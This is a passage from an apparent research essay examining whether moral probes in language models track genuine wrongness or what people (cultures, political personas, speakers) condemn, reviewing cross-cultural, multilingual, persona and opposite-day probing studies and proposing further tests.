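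The best reply is that some moral errors rested on factual errors, which people can check without relying on moral consensus. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. Later measurements of babies' stress responses gave strong evidence against that belief. Those doctors already accepted that inflicting severe pain needlessly is wrong, so the practice was a mistake by their own principle. Claims about innate racial differences in intelligence, which helped to justify slavery, can also be challenged on factual grounds. Sturgeon and colleagues included such claims in their set of false statements.

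Other errors involved inconsistency. Logic alone can show that someone who believed both that all people have a natural right to liberty and that some people may own others had to give up one of these beliefs or explain the exception.

A researcher could use this reply to build part of a moral TruthfulQA, made up of acts that most people approve of only because they are mistaken about the facts. Many people would think it kind to release an unwanted goldfish into a pond, for example, because they don't know that released goldfish can harm the wildlife there. The researcher would label each act by applying a principle that the annotators already accept to the correct facts, so the label would differ from their verdict. A probe that tracks what most people condemn should miss these cases, while one that tracks wrongness should catch them if the principle is right and the model has learned the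 facts.

But this method has limits. Showing that an argument for a practice rests on a false claim doesn't prove that the practice is wrong, since its defenders may have other arguments. If two beliefs are inconsistent, at least one is mistaken, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. A slaveholder could have restored consistency by denying that all people have a right to liberty, and some defenders of slavery did. Experts who know about goldfish also write that releasing them is wrong, so a probe that succeeded on that example might be tracking what the experts wrote.

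The method also leaves out wrongs that people accept knowing all the facts and without contradicting themselves. No agreed principle implies that these acts are wrong, so a researcher who labelled them wrong would have to defend a moral claim that most people reject.

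## Whether moral probes carry one culture's verdicts

Cultures disagree about many acts, so researchers can fit a probe to one culture's verdicts and test it on acts that another culture judges differently. They can see whose verdicts the probe matches without deciding which culture is right. If a probe fitted to American and British labels still matches American and British verdicts about life in Egypt or India, it probably detects what its annotators condemn.

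### English-speaking labels and foreign manners

Ramezani and Xu tested six base models and their assistant versions this way. They fitted their main probes to 6,658 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, which people in the United States, Canada and Great Britain had labelled. They fitted a second set to the vignettes from moral psychology, which also came from English-speaking countries. The best probe, on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, classified 82.3% of new ETHICS scenarios and 92.0% of new vignettes correctly. In this study the direction points from unethical to ethical, so a high score means approval.

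The foreign norms came from *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), which built a benchmark from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. The benchmark covers eating, visiting, gift-giving and basic manners in 75 countries. A language model turned each norm into a short story that ends with a question about whether the character behaved acceptably. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer is no, because the story is based on Egyptian etiquette, in which a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Ramezani and Xu used 943 stories in which the character follows the local norm and 875 in which the character breaks it. The stories never name the country.

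Their alignment score is the cosine between a story's activation h and the ethics direction θ:

alignment = (h · θ) / (|h| |θ|)

They compared this score with two measures of how strongly the model leans towards the wrong answer:

- negativity bias = log [p(no) / p(yes)], for stories where the correct answer is yes
- positivity bias = log [p(yes) / p(no)], for stories where the correct answer is no

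Suppose a character follows the local norm and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "no" and 0.2 to "yes". The negativity bias is then log 3, or about 1.1. It would be negative if "yes" were more likely than "no".

In the assistant version of Llama 2 13B, alignment correlated with negativity bias at −0.545 and with positivity bias at 0.588. Positivity bias is the reciprocal of negativity bias, so the opposite signs are consistent. The model answered yes more readily to stories that scored high on the ethics direction, whatever the local norm was. The table lists each model's base version first and its assistant version second.

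| Model | Probe accuracy on ETHICS | Correlation with negativity bias | Correlation with positivity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.67 / 0.71 | −0.30 / −0.29 | 0.02 / −0.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 / 0.81 | −0.30 / −0.55 | 0.32 / 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 / 0.82 | −0.40 / −0.64 | 0.33 / 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 / 0.78 | −0.50 / −0.70 | 0.22 / 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.60 / 0.62 | −0.10 / 0.02 | −0.02 / −0.07 |
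| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.05 / −0.27 | −0.03 / 0.15 |

Google's Gemma 2 models are the main exception, and Llama 2 7B shows only half of the pattern. These models also have the weakest probes. The probe on the smaller Gemma base model was right only 60% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. We shouldn't expect a direction that barely separates right from wrong in ETHICS to predict much about table manners.

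Assistant training strengthened both correlations in the three models with good probes, although it hardly changed the probes' accuracy. Ramezani and Xu suggest that this training intensifies a model's representation of ethical principles and makes it judge other cultures' norms more rigidly. The training might instead make the answers less noisy, since base models haven't been trained to answer yes-or-no questions.

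### What the direction predicts

These correlations relate the ethics direction to the model's own answers, not to public opinion in any country. We would expect them if the direction tracked Western approval and the model used it to judge foreign manners, but also if it tracked approval of any sort or just the model's tendency to say yes. The last explanation is plausible because Lu and colleagues found a direction that tracks both what a model treats as good and what it accepts as true.

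Steering doesn't settle the matter. When Ramezani and Xu added the ethics direction to the middle-layer activations of the Llama 2 13B assistant, the model rejected fewer acceptable norms and approved more unacceptable ones. Its F1 score also rose. F1 combines the share of the model's yes answers that are correct with the share of acceptable norms it approves. Ramezani and Xu take the improvement as support for their view that a poor fit with the ethics direction makes models worse at judging other cultures' norms.

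A higher F1 score doesn't require any knowledge of other cultures, though. A model that answered yes to all 1,818 stories would score

F1 = (2 × 943) / (2 × 943 + 875) = 0.68

Without steering, the two versions of Llama 2 7B scored only 0.56 and 0.47, so the 20% improvement from steering could come from more frequent yes answers. The experiment does show that the direction affects verdicts about manners, which a direction specific to moral wrongness should barely affect.

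Ramezani and Xu also used 1,227 multiple-choice questions from CulturalBench, which name the culture. One is about whether people in Poland smile a lot when they meet. The correct answer is that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, but the model in the example chose "smile warmly and keep eye contact". When the Llama 2 13B assistant made such mistakes, its chosen answers tended to score higher on the ethics direction than the correct ones (a standardised difference of 0.51, usually considered medium). The base version showed no such difference. A direction for pleasantness would give the same result, because the warm smile is the more pleasant description, though Americans may well also find it more polite.

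The regional comparison is better evidence that moral probes find what people say is wrong. Ramezani and Xu compared alignment scores for only the acceptable norms, across all 12 models. Norms from North America, Europe and Central Asia scored highest, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa scored lowest. Norms from high-income countries also scored higher than those from low-income countries. All these norms are acceptable where they apply, so it isn't obvious why a probe for wrongness would score them differently by region or wealth.

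Still, the ranking could reflect familiarity. English text describes American and European habits far more often than others, and a model may treat an unfamiliar custom as odd without representing anyone's disapproval. Ramezani and Xu propose comparing norms that appear often in training text with norms that appear rarely. If familiarity explains the ranking, an African custom should score as high as a European one that appears equally often in the text.

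### Etiquette and morality

Someone who thinks the probes find what is wrong can object that these norms are a poor test, because Ramezani and Xu describe them as typically carrying little moral weight. Finishing your plate in Cairo is not wrong in the way that theft is, so we shouldn't expect a probe for wrongness to predict how Egyptians judge it. The training labels are also less distinctively Western than their origin suggests, since workers in India agreed with most of the labels they checked.

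The objection explains why the probe fails to match local etiquette, but not why it predicts the model's answers about etiquette. If the direction were specific to wrongness, harmless stories about dinners and gifts should all score about the same, and the small differences between them should barely predict those answers. The correlations of up to 0.7 suggest that the direction covers manners as well as morals. That fits the finding by Liga and colleagues that the same parts of a model affect its answers about immoral, rude and imprudent acts.

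The defender could answer that manners matter morally because they express respect. Insulting a host is unkind anywhere, but an empty plate is an insult in one country and a compliment in another. On this view, the same principle applies to different facts. A perspective-free representation could then give different verdicts on the same dinner in Cairo and in London, if the model were given the location. The stories leave out the location, so even a perfect detector of wrongness would misclassify some of them.

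A better experiment would separately vary where an act happens and who judges it. Moving Michael's dinner to London changes the facts, so the output of a probe that detects wrongness may change too. Asking what an Egyptian would think of a dinner in London changes only the judge. That should not affect a representation of wrongness that is independent of perspective, but it should change a representation of the imagined judge's verdict.

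Newer models can use the location when they have it. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same benchmark and told them the country. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.53 at judging whether a character had followed the local norm, from 0.10 for Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Ministral to 0.88 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this success may come from manners that are much the same everywhere. The experiment can't rule that out, because it didn't test the models on the story alone.

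Singh and colleagues also asked models whether a norm applied to a story, which doesn't depend on whether the character behaved well. Five small open models confused the two questions. Even with the norm in the prompt, they said it didn't apply about 38 percentage points more often when the character broke it than when the character followed it. The two larger closed models did not make this mistake. Most of the models that Ramezani and Xu probed are about the same size as the five small ones, so their judgments of good and bad may also affect their answers to other questions.

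Researchers could test the etiquette objection with the dataset from *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has 975 norms that annotators judged universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 that they judged specific to one community, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. Llama 3.1 70B sorted 98.1% of them correctly, so open models have the information needed to tell the two kinds apart. Researchers could write an action that breaks each norm and check whether the ethics direction responds mainly to violations of the universal ones.

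A probe might tell the dataset's universal norms from its specific ones by their wording, because many universal norms come from human-rights documents and ethics benchmarks, including ETHICS itself, while many specific ones come from surveys of researchers in each country. A norm that binds only one community can also concern something its members take very seriously, such as living together before marriage. And since almost everyone condemns torture, a strong response to the universal norms would show that the probe separates morality from etiquette, but not that it separates wrongness from condemnation.

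### Moral judgments in several languages

Work on several languages has looked at more serious acts. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) extended the early moral direction of Schramowski and colleagues to Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. They used a multilingual model, XLM-R, and a separate model for each language. The scores had correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 with people's ratings, and the five separate models' scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with one another.

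Models trained mostly on different text therefore ranked actions in much the same order, as we would expect if their verdicts had a common cause. But the actions were not chosen to bring out cultural differences, and Hämmerl and colleagues had tuned all the models on translations of the same English dataset. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), the same team found correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 between languages in a version of XLM-R trained to represent translations alike. Such training could make the model's moral verdicts agree across languages even where the speakers of those languages disagree.

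Where scores did differ between languages, the cause was often a misinterpreted phrase. XLM-R gave the German for "I'll strangle you!" a score of 0.90, near the good end of the scale. It also gave a positive score to "Pures Gift" ("pure poison"), probably because *Gift* looks like the English word. On a questionnaire about moral foundations, none of the models reproduced the average pattern of answers of people in the countries compared.

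These models are old and small, but later ones have a similar problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 open models in six languages and found that their verdicts changed substantially with the language but did not match the values of its speakers. The models' reasons were more alike across languages than their verdicts, and a search of training text suggested that the models had not simply copied the same passages in each language. A defender of the wrongness reading could take the similar reasons as a sign of a common cause. On the record reading, the models' reasons are similar because people writing in different languages give similar reasons.

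*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with public opinion. It uses two large international surveys in which people rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers asked the model 13 of the survey questions in the languages that each country's interviewers had used. Its answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and western European countries.

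On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers stayed within the range typical of Western publics, whatever the language of the question. One passage in the paper describes the model as stricter than non-Western publics on these questions, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper because Western publics are more accepting. But on political violence, which people almost everywhere reject, the model's answers varied widely between languages and were generally more permissive than public opinion.

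On tax fraud, bribery and fare-dodging, the model was harsher than the public in most countries surveyed. A record of what people condemn could produce verdicts stricter than people's own. If 60% of respondents answer 1 and the rest average 6, the mean is 3, but a model that gives the most common answer would output 1.

Language is also a rough stand-in for culture. The surveys used only Spanish in both Argentina and Mexico, so the method assigns both countries the same model answers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) adds that most such studies change the language of the question and of the model's reasoning together, or change only the question's, so they can't tell which one affects the verdict. Models may also contain more information about local values than their answers show. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved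 and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often give English-centred answers in other languages even though they retain local knowledge.

In the survey results, changing the language did little to move the model away from Western opinion on sexual and medical questions. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that a model's verdict follows the speaker it imitates. The results fit well with the idea that the model has recorded what Westerners condemn. But someone who thinks Western publics are right about homosexuality and divorce can say that the model has found the correct answers, and the results can't rule that out. Assistant training may also have shaped the answers, and Vicario and colleagues did not examine activations.

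### Disagreements that would tell the readings apart

A stronger test needs acts that people in different cultures regard as serious but judge differently. Ramezani and Xu suggest polygamy, child marriage and substance use, and propose rating each norm for its moral weight to see whether the ethics direction predicts more about the weightier ones. Data on moral trade-offs, such as those involving people's age or social status, could also be used. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) examined whether models reproduce differences between countries in how strongly people favour one side of a trade-off. Across 864 pairwise comparisons of countries, the rank correlation was only 0.086, and Mistral Large, the best model, reached 0.315.

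Researchers also need labels from several cultures. Ramezani and Xu propose fitting a separate ethics direction for each culture, but they could not do this because few such datasets exist. Researchers would have to score separately the acts that the cultures judge differently, because a probe that only reproduces one culture's verdicts also matches another culture's labels wherever the two agree.

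A researcher could fit one probe to each culture's labels and run both on new acts that the cultures dispute. If each probe matches its own annotators' judgments, the model represents both sets of verdicts, as the record reading predicts when a model stores condemnation by group. The model might also represent wrongness. If the probes agree, they have probably found something more general than either culture's opinion, but it could be average condemnation, weighted toward the cultures that publish most.

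The disputed acts should also include practices that most Western people accept and many others condemn, such as eating meat, which many people in India think is wrong, or leaving elderly parents to live alone. If the acts all concerned sexual morality, a probe that matched Western opinion could be tracking either the West's verdicts or, as many Western readers would say, the right ones. A probe that matched Western opinion across the wider set would be hard to explain as a detector of wrongness, unless Western opinion were right every time.

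## How moral probes behave on contested issues when a model takes a side

People in the same country also disagree about serious moral questions, and language models match people's verdicts less closely when people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct. In one, someone with two children could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate degree but doesn't want to. The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then measured the gap between the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and the share from the model.

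The gap between the models' judgments and people's was small where at least 90% of people agreed, and it grew as agreement fell. Where people were almost evenly split, it reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for a panel that pooled the answers of several models. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because the models often settled on a single verdict. If a model always gives the majority's verdict, the gap is 0.05 when people split 95 to 5 and 0.45 when they split 55 to 45.

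Russo and colleagues told the models which values to weigh, drawing a new set for each answer from the values people tend to cite on the topic. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. So models can produce verdicts on both sides in roughly the proportions people do, although by default they tend to pick one side.

### The same probes under two personas

These results concern what models answer. To find out whether a moral probe's output also depends on the side a model takes, Kozlowski and colleagues fitted three kinds of probe to their uncontroversial actions while Llama 3.1 8B had no persona:

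- a logistic regression on all 4,096 numbers in the activation
- a logistic regression on eight features from a sparse autoencoder
- a probe built from the model's activations for chosen words, such as "honorable" and "fair" on one side and "evil" and "inhumane" on the other

The word-based probe guards against the possibility that a fitted probe has learned a quirk in the wording of the training sentences. In the word-based probe, fitting set only how much each word counted and could not move a word to the other side.

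The researchers then kept the probes fixed and ran them on 300 contested first-person actions, covering 30 topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. The actions came in opposing pairs, one they expected liberals to endorse and one they expected conservatives to endorse. They gave the model its persona with a one-sentence instruction, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican".

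| Actions | Persona | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | None | About 99% classified correctly |
| Uncontroversial | Liberal or conservative | Accuracy stayed high |
| Contested, conservative side | Liberal | Median probability of "acceptable" 3–21% |
| Contested, conservative side | Conservative | Median probability of "acceptable" 67–97% |

The ranges cover the three probes. With no persona, the probes already classified nearly all the liberal stances as acceptable, so the liberal persona had little room to raise their scores. The conservative persona moved the scores for these stances towards "unacceptable".

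In the probe's formula, σ(θ · h + b), the weights θ and the constant b were the same under both personas, so the whole change came from the activation h. A probability of 21% corresponds to a θ · h + b of −1.3, and 67% to 0.7. The median sum for conservative stances therefore rose by at least 2 in every probe when the persona changed from liberal to conservative.

Schouten and colleagues found that truth probes can react to irrelevant text placed before a statement. This can't explain the result here, because the two instructions are almost identical in length and wording, yet they moved probe scores for the same actions in opposite directions.

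Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The difference between the personas was close to zero in the early layers and appeared roughly 40% to 50% of the way through the network.

One weakness is that a language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted which side would endorse each action, and nobody checked the predictions against a survey. But putting some actions on the wrong side would probably make the difference between the personas look smaller than it is.

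The condition without a persona isn't neutral either, because Llama 3.1 8B tends to endorse liberal positions when it has no instructions. The probes' output agreed with its answers in that condition, but a single sentence about party membership was enough to make the same probes' output contradict those answers. Even someone who thinks liberals are right about most of these issues therefore has reason to doubt that the probes had found the correct verdicts.

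### How a persona rearranges words

Kozlowski and colleagues also examined how the personas change the relations between concepts. They put 9,493 common words into short prompts, such as a question about what a word means to the model, and averaged each word's activations into one list of numbers. They built axes such as good–bad from ten pairs of opposites, using the difference of means. A word's position on an axis is the cosine between its averaged activation and the axis. The table shows how closely words' positions on the liberal–conservative axis matched their positions on the good–bad axis.

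| Persona | Strength of correlation | Words nearer "good" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | Neither side |
| Helpful assistant | 0.21 | Only a weak relation |
| Liberal | 0.75 | Liberal |
| Conservative | 0.79 | Conservative |

The axes also moved. The liberal direction had a cosine of 0.39 with "good" under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one, so "good" lay in the conservative direction under the conservative persona. The cosines for "us", "successful", "strong" and "wise" changed sign in the same way. Other changes were less obvious from the instruction. For example, "hard" had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona and only 0.08 under the liberal one.

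To compare models, the researchers subtracted each cosine under the conservative persona from the matching one under the liberal persona. For the liberal and good axes, the difference is 0.39 − (−0.47) = 0.86. The 33 axes give 528 such differences per model, and these had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of the eight models. The models had learned very similar contrasts between the two personas, though training on much the same text could by itself explain the similarity.

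Kozlowski and colleagues also trained simple word models from scratch on liberal text and on conservative text, using about 69 million tokens of news, podcasts and campaign emails for each side. The differences between the liberal and conservative word models correlated with the differences between the personas at 0.64 on average. A persona thus gives the model's concepts a structure similar to the one in that side's own writing. This strongly supports the record reading for word associations, but the comparison didn't test verdicts on actions.

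The rearranged concepts also affect the model's answers. The researchers steered the model along one axis, such as soft–hard, while it rated words on another, such as good–bad. The side effects on the ratings correlated more strongly with the cosines from the persona in use (0.59 and 0.74) than with those from the opposite persona (0.44 and 0.57).

### Directions for political perspective

For a persona to have these effects, the model must represent whose perspective it is taking. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such a representation in three open models with 7 billion parameters. They asked the models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, then fitted a probe to each attention head's output to predict the politician's score on a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records.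 Predictions from the best heads had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes fitted to shuffled scores.

Probes fitted only to politicians also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, which suggests the models had not simply memorised the politicians' scores along with their names. In one model's essay on abortion, the probe output moved to the liberal side at a phrase about a woman's right to decide and to the conservative side at a phrase about ending a human life. The direction evidently follows the perspective of the words being written, even when the model has no assigned persona.

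In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Kozlowski and colleagues used. Tam fitted probes to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and at layer 18 the direction separated the two parties with an AUROC of 0.945. When asked, the model named the correct party for only 64.4% of the tweets, so it represents more about a writer's party than is apparent from its answers.

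Steering along this direction could reverse the model's position. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model praised the policy as more equitable when pushed to the left and called it a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed to the right. But it opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. The model also invented quotations in the steered text, usually attributing them to real people and organisations on the matching side. Tam concludes that the direction encodes both ideology and who says what for which side. This conclusion is close to the record reading.

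*The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of this model along the same direction and reports that assistant training leaves the partisan structure intact, which suggests that the structure comes from learning to predict text.

However, a single left–right axis is too simple to predict a speaker's verdict on every issue. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In Llama 3 8B, it found that statements favouring free markets, a right-wing position in the paper's scheme, overlapped with statements favouring civil liberty, a left-wing one. A model therefore needs more information than a speaker's left–right position to predict a libertarian's verdicts.

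### An ethics direction on opposite day

A direction that looks moral may also track something shallower than anyone's moral view. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted an "ethics" direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They answered each yes-or-no ethics question both ways and trained a logistic regression on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to tell the ethical answer from the unethical one.

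They then told the model that it was opposite day, so it should answer every question with the reverse of the real answer, and added two examples of reversed answers. To measure the effect, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the ethical answer and a⁻ is the unethical one. If the ethical answer scores 2 and the unethical one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 1, the question subtracts 2. The margin was positive without the instruction, but it turned negative over the three exchanges. The same thing happened in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, though the results were noisier.

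Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the direction may represent which answer the model treats as correct in the situation, and that it never represented ethics. Assistant training usually leads the model to treat the ethical answer as correct, so the two are hard to tell apart until an instruction makes them differ.

Opposite day also separates what a speaker believes from what they will say, because someone who plays the game and answers that theft is fine still thinks theft is wrong. If this direction represented the speaker's sincere verdict, it should have kept its margin. It reversed instead, as a direction for the expected answer should.

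The same concern applies to the political personas. Kozlowski and colleagues probed the last token before the model's answer, where the activation helps determine the answer's first word, so their probes might be detecting whether the model is about to approve. This would also explain why the probe scores for ordinary actions reversed on opposite day but not under the personas. The opposite-day game changes the expected answer to every question, while a party label changes it only where the parties disagree.

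For factual questions, Lampinen and colleagues tried to stop the direction from tracking the expected answer by including opposite-day examples in its training data. The new direction still reversed when they replayed conversations in which the model had taken an unusual position. After a conversation about machine consciousness, it reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", while basic science questions were largely unaffected. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, it flipped back and forth as the speakers alternated. Two science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, so the content mattered less than the role the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues did not repeat the opposite-day training for the ethics direction.

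### Three explanations of the flips

In the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, contested actions may have changed sides because the probe finds the verdict of the speaker the model is imitating. This is the simplest explanation, and it is one version of the record reading. On this view, ordinary actions, such as lying to a supervisor, kept their scores because liberals and conservatives both condemn them. Given the opposite-day result, the verdict may be the one the speaker is expected to give, whether or not the speaker believes it.

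Alternatively, the model may have a single axis for good and bad with a fixed meaning, while the persona changes how the model represents the action being scored. The model might represent a strike as solidarity under the liberal persona and as coercion under the conservative one, and the axis would score solidarity as good and coercion as bad under either persona. Ordinary actions would keep their scores because both personas treat cruelty and deceit as bad. If so, the axis should respond to many kinds of approval, including non-moral ones. The word experiment fits this prediction, since the liberal direction moved towards "strong", "successful" and "wise" as well as "good".

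Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for a shared axis in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B, with no persona, choose the task it preferred from each of thousands of pairs, and fitted a probe to predict its preferences. They then ran the probe on conversations in which the model had carried out either a harmful task or a harmless one on the same topic. On average, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones by default, but 1.15 higher when the model played an evil persona.

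A probe fitted to a separate model that only encodes the content of text gave harmful tasks lower scores under both personas, by 3.23 and 1.01. The other probe's flip is therefore hard to attribute to the wording of the conversations alone.

A probe trained on the default persona made predictions that correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's choices. If it had learned only the default persona's preferences, this figure should have been about −0.15, the correlation between the two personas' preferences. Steering along the probe's direction also controlled the choices of all six other personas tested. However, each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on, so the direction was only partly shared. In the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B, probes did not transfer at all between the default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

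Gilg and colleagues measured preferences, which can differ from moral verdicts. A villain can want to do something while knowing it is wrong, so a direction for wrongness might stay the same under an evil persona even though the preference direction flips.

The explanation most favourable to the view that probes detect wrongness is that the persona changes the model's factual assumptions. A liberal persona might assume that a gun in the house endangers the family, and a conservative persona that it protects them. The same principle would then lead to opposite verdicts on owning a gun, and a probe that detected wrongness would change its output. Ordinary actions, such as lying to a supervisor, would keep their scores because both sides agree on their consequences.

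This explanation gets some support from Kozlowski and colleagues, who ran three truth probes on 360 contested claims about subjects such as elections, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. The probes usually classified liberal claims as true when the model had no persona, but the median probability they gave those claims fell well below 50% under the conservative persona. So a political persona can change what the model represents as true. However, the probes still classified many conservative claims as untrue under the conservative persona, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a historical figure barely made that figure's false beliefs look true.

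Factual assumptions can't explain everything, though. The opposite-day instruction gives the model no new facts about theft or cruelty, but the ethics direction still reversed. People who agree on the facts of fetal development still disagree about abortion. If the scores for abortion changed as much as those for issues where the facts are disputed, different factual assumptions would be unlikely to explain the change.

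All three explanations predict that ordinary actions keep their scores under both political personas. Their predictions differ for a persona who knows the facts and sincerely approves of something both parties condemn, such as theft.

| What the persona changes | Why ordinary actions kept their scores | Predicted score for theft under a persona who approves of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose verdict the probe finds | Both parties condemn them | Acceptable |
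| What feeds into one good–bad axis | Both personas treat cruelty and deceit as bad | Acceptable |
| The model's factual assumptions | Neither party disputes the facts | Wrong |

The two personas never disagreed about ordinary actions, so the probe's 99% accuracy on those actions doesn't show that part of its output is independent of perspective.

The flips rule out some simple accounts of what a moral probe finds. A probe that found only average condemnation, or only one fixed group's verdict, would have given each contested action about the same score under both personas. A probe that found only wrongness would have done the same, unless the persona had changed the facts the model assumed.

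The probe could still be tracking a blend of wrongness and the speaker's verdict. Suppose it adds a part w that is the same for every speaker to a part s that follows the speaker's verdict, with positive numbers meaning acceptable. For a contested action with w = −0.5, let s be −2 under the liberal persona and 2 under the conservative one. The sums are −2.5 and 1.5, which give probabilities of 8% and 82%, much like the medians that Kozlowski and colleagues found. An ordinary lie with w = −3 and s = −2 gets less than 1% under both personas. On the contested action, the speaker's verdict outweighs w, which could again be average condemnation instead of wrongness.

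## Tests that could separate wrongness from condemnation

The political personas changed a speaker's opinion only of acts the two parties already disagreed about. A stronger test would change people's opinion of an act that almost everyone condemns, or remove the influence of opinion from the probe's output. Researchers lack moral labels independent of people's judgments, so most such tests can show only whether a probe's output follows opinion, not whether it is correct.

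### A cruel act that everyone approves of

Imagine a country called Varn, where adults burn a child's hand when the child breaks a plate. One prompt adds that everyone in Varn approves of this, and another adds that everyone there condemns it. The act and the child's pain are the same in both, and only the stated opinion changes. The predictions depend on what the probe has found:

| What the probe finds | Score for the burning when Varn approves |
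|---|---|
| Wrongness | Stays high |
| Condemnation by the people in the text | Falls to the level of a harmless act |
| Average condemnation in the training text | Stays high |
| A blend of wrongness and local condemnation | Falls part of the way |

The first and third rows match because real writers condemn burning children whatever people in the invented country of Varn think, so this test can't tell wrongness from average condemnation. If the probe follows the current speaker, the result will depend on who is talking, so researchers should write versions of the prompts narrated by an outsider and by someone from Varn.

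From the 1970s, developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues asked children a similar question, whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if teachers permit it and no rule forbids it, but that calling a teacher by first name is fine if the teacher agrees. Psychologists call this the moral/conventional distinction. According to *Questioning origins*, Turiel took it as evidence that people treat moral norms as universal and independent of authority from an early age.

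A test with Varn should also include a conventional act, such as calling teachers by their first names. If the prompt says that everyone in Varn approves of this, the probe's score for it should fall unless the probe responds to neither local opinion nor local custom. This checks that the model has processed the sentence about what people in Varn think.

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) questioned Turiel's conclusion, pointing out that almost all the evidence came from the kinds of harm that children do in a schoolyard. When they asked people online about a wider range of harms, they did not find the same pattern. In one case, an officer harshly beats a sailor who fell asleep on watch. People judged the officer guilty if this happened on a modern oil tanker, but less guilty, or not guilty, if it happened on a sailing ship in the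 1600s, when such punishment was customary.

*Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* offers another explanation of this result. People may have excused an officer who sincerely believed the punishment was right, without agreeing that it was. A probe's score could fall for the same reason, so the prompts should describe the practice rather than a particular person who follows it.

The dispute is still open. Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied to critics of the 2007 study in *On the Morality of Harm*, and Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys work that has led many researchers to doubt that moral judgments are a distinctive kind. If people's verdicts on serious harms do vary with local custom, the predictions of a model that predicts those verdicts well should vary in the same way.

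A probe might also react to the word "approves" itself. Liga and colleagues found that the features they had identified as moral mostly responded to the word "morally" at the end of a prompt, even when the prompt was about a harvest. A prompt in which everyone in Varn approves of a new bridge would show how much the word matters. The victims should also be people who can't consent, such as children. If adult victims approved of what happened to them, their consent might make the act less wrong, and a detector of wrongness would then give it a lower score, just as a detector of condemnation would.

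Even a perfectly steady score would show that the model treats the verdict as independent of opinion, not that the verdict is right. Many people have been certain that homosexuality is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and a model trained on their writing could give it the same high score in every imaginary society.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also change the opinions in the training text. Modern writers condemn slavery and many other practices that people once accepted, so researchers can't use a model trained on modern text to test what a probe would find if most writers approved of those practices. Asking such a model to write as someone from the past doesn't solve this. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that the model may still bring in present-day knowledge and norms, however carefully researchers prompt or tune it.

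Several teams have trained models from scratch on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with an earlier cut-off. Events after the cut-off are more surprising to such models than earlier events, while events from all periods are about equally surprising to Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the cut-offs keep later knowledge out of the historical models.

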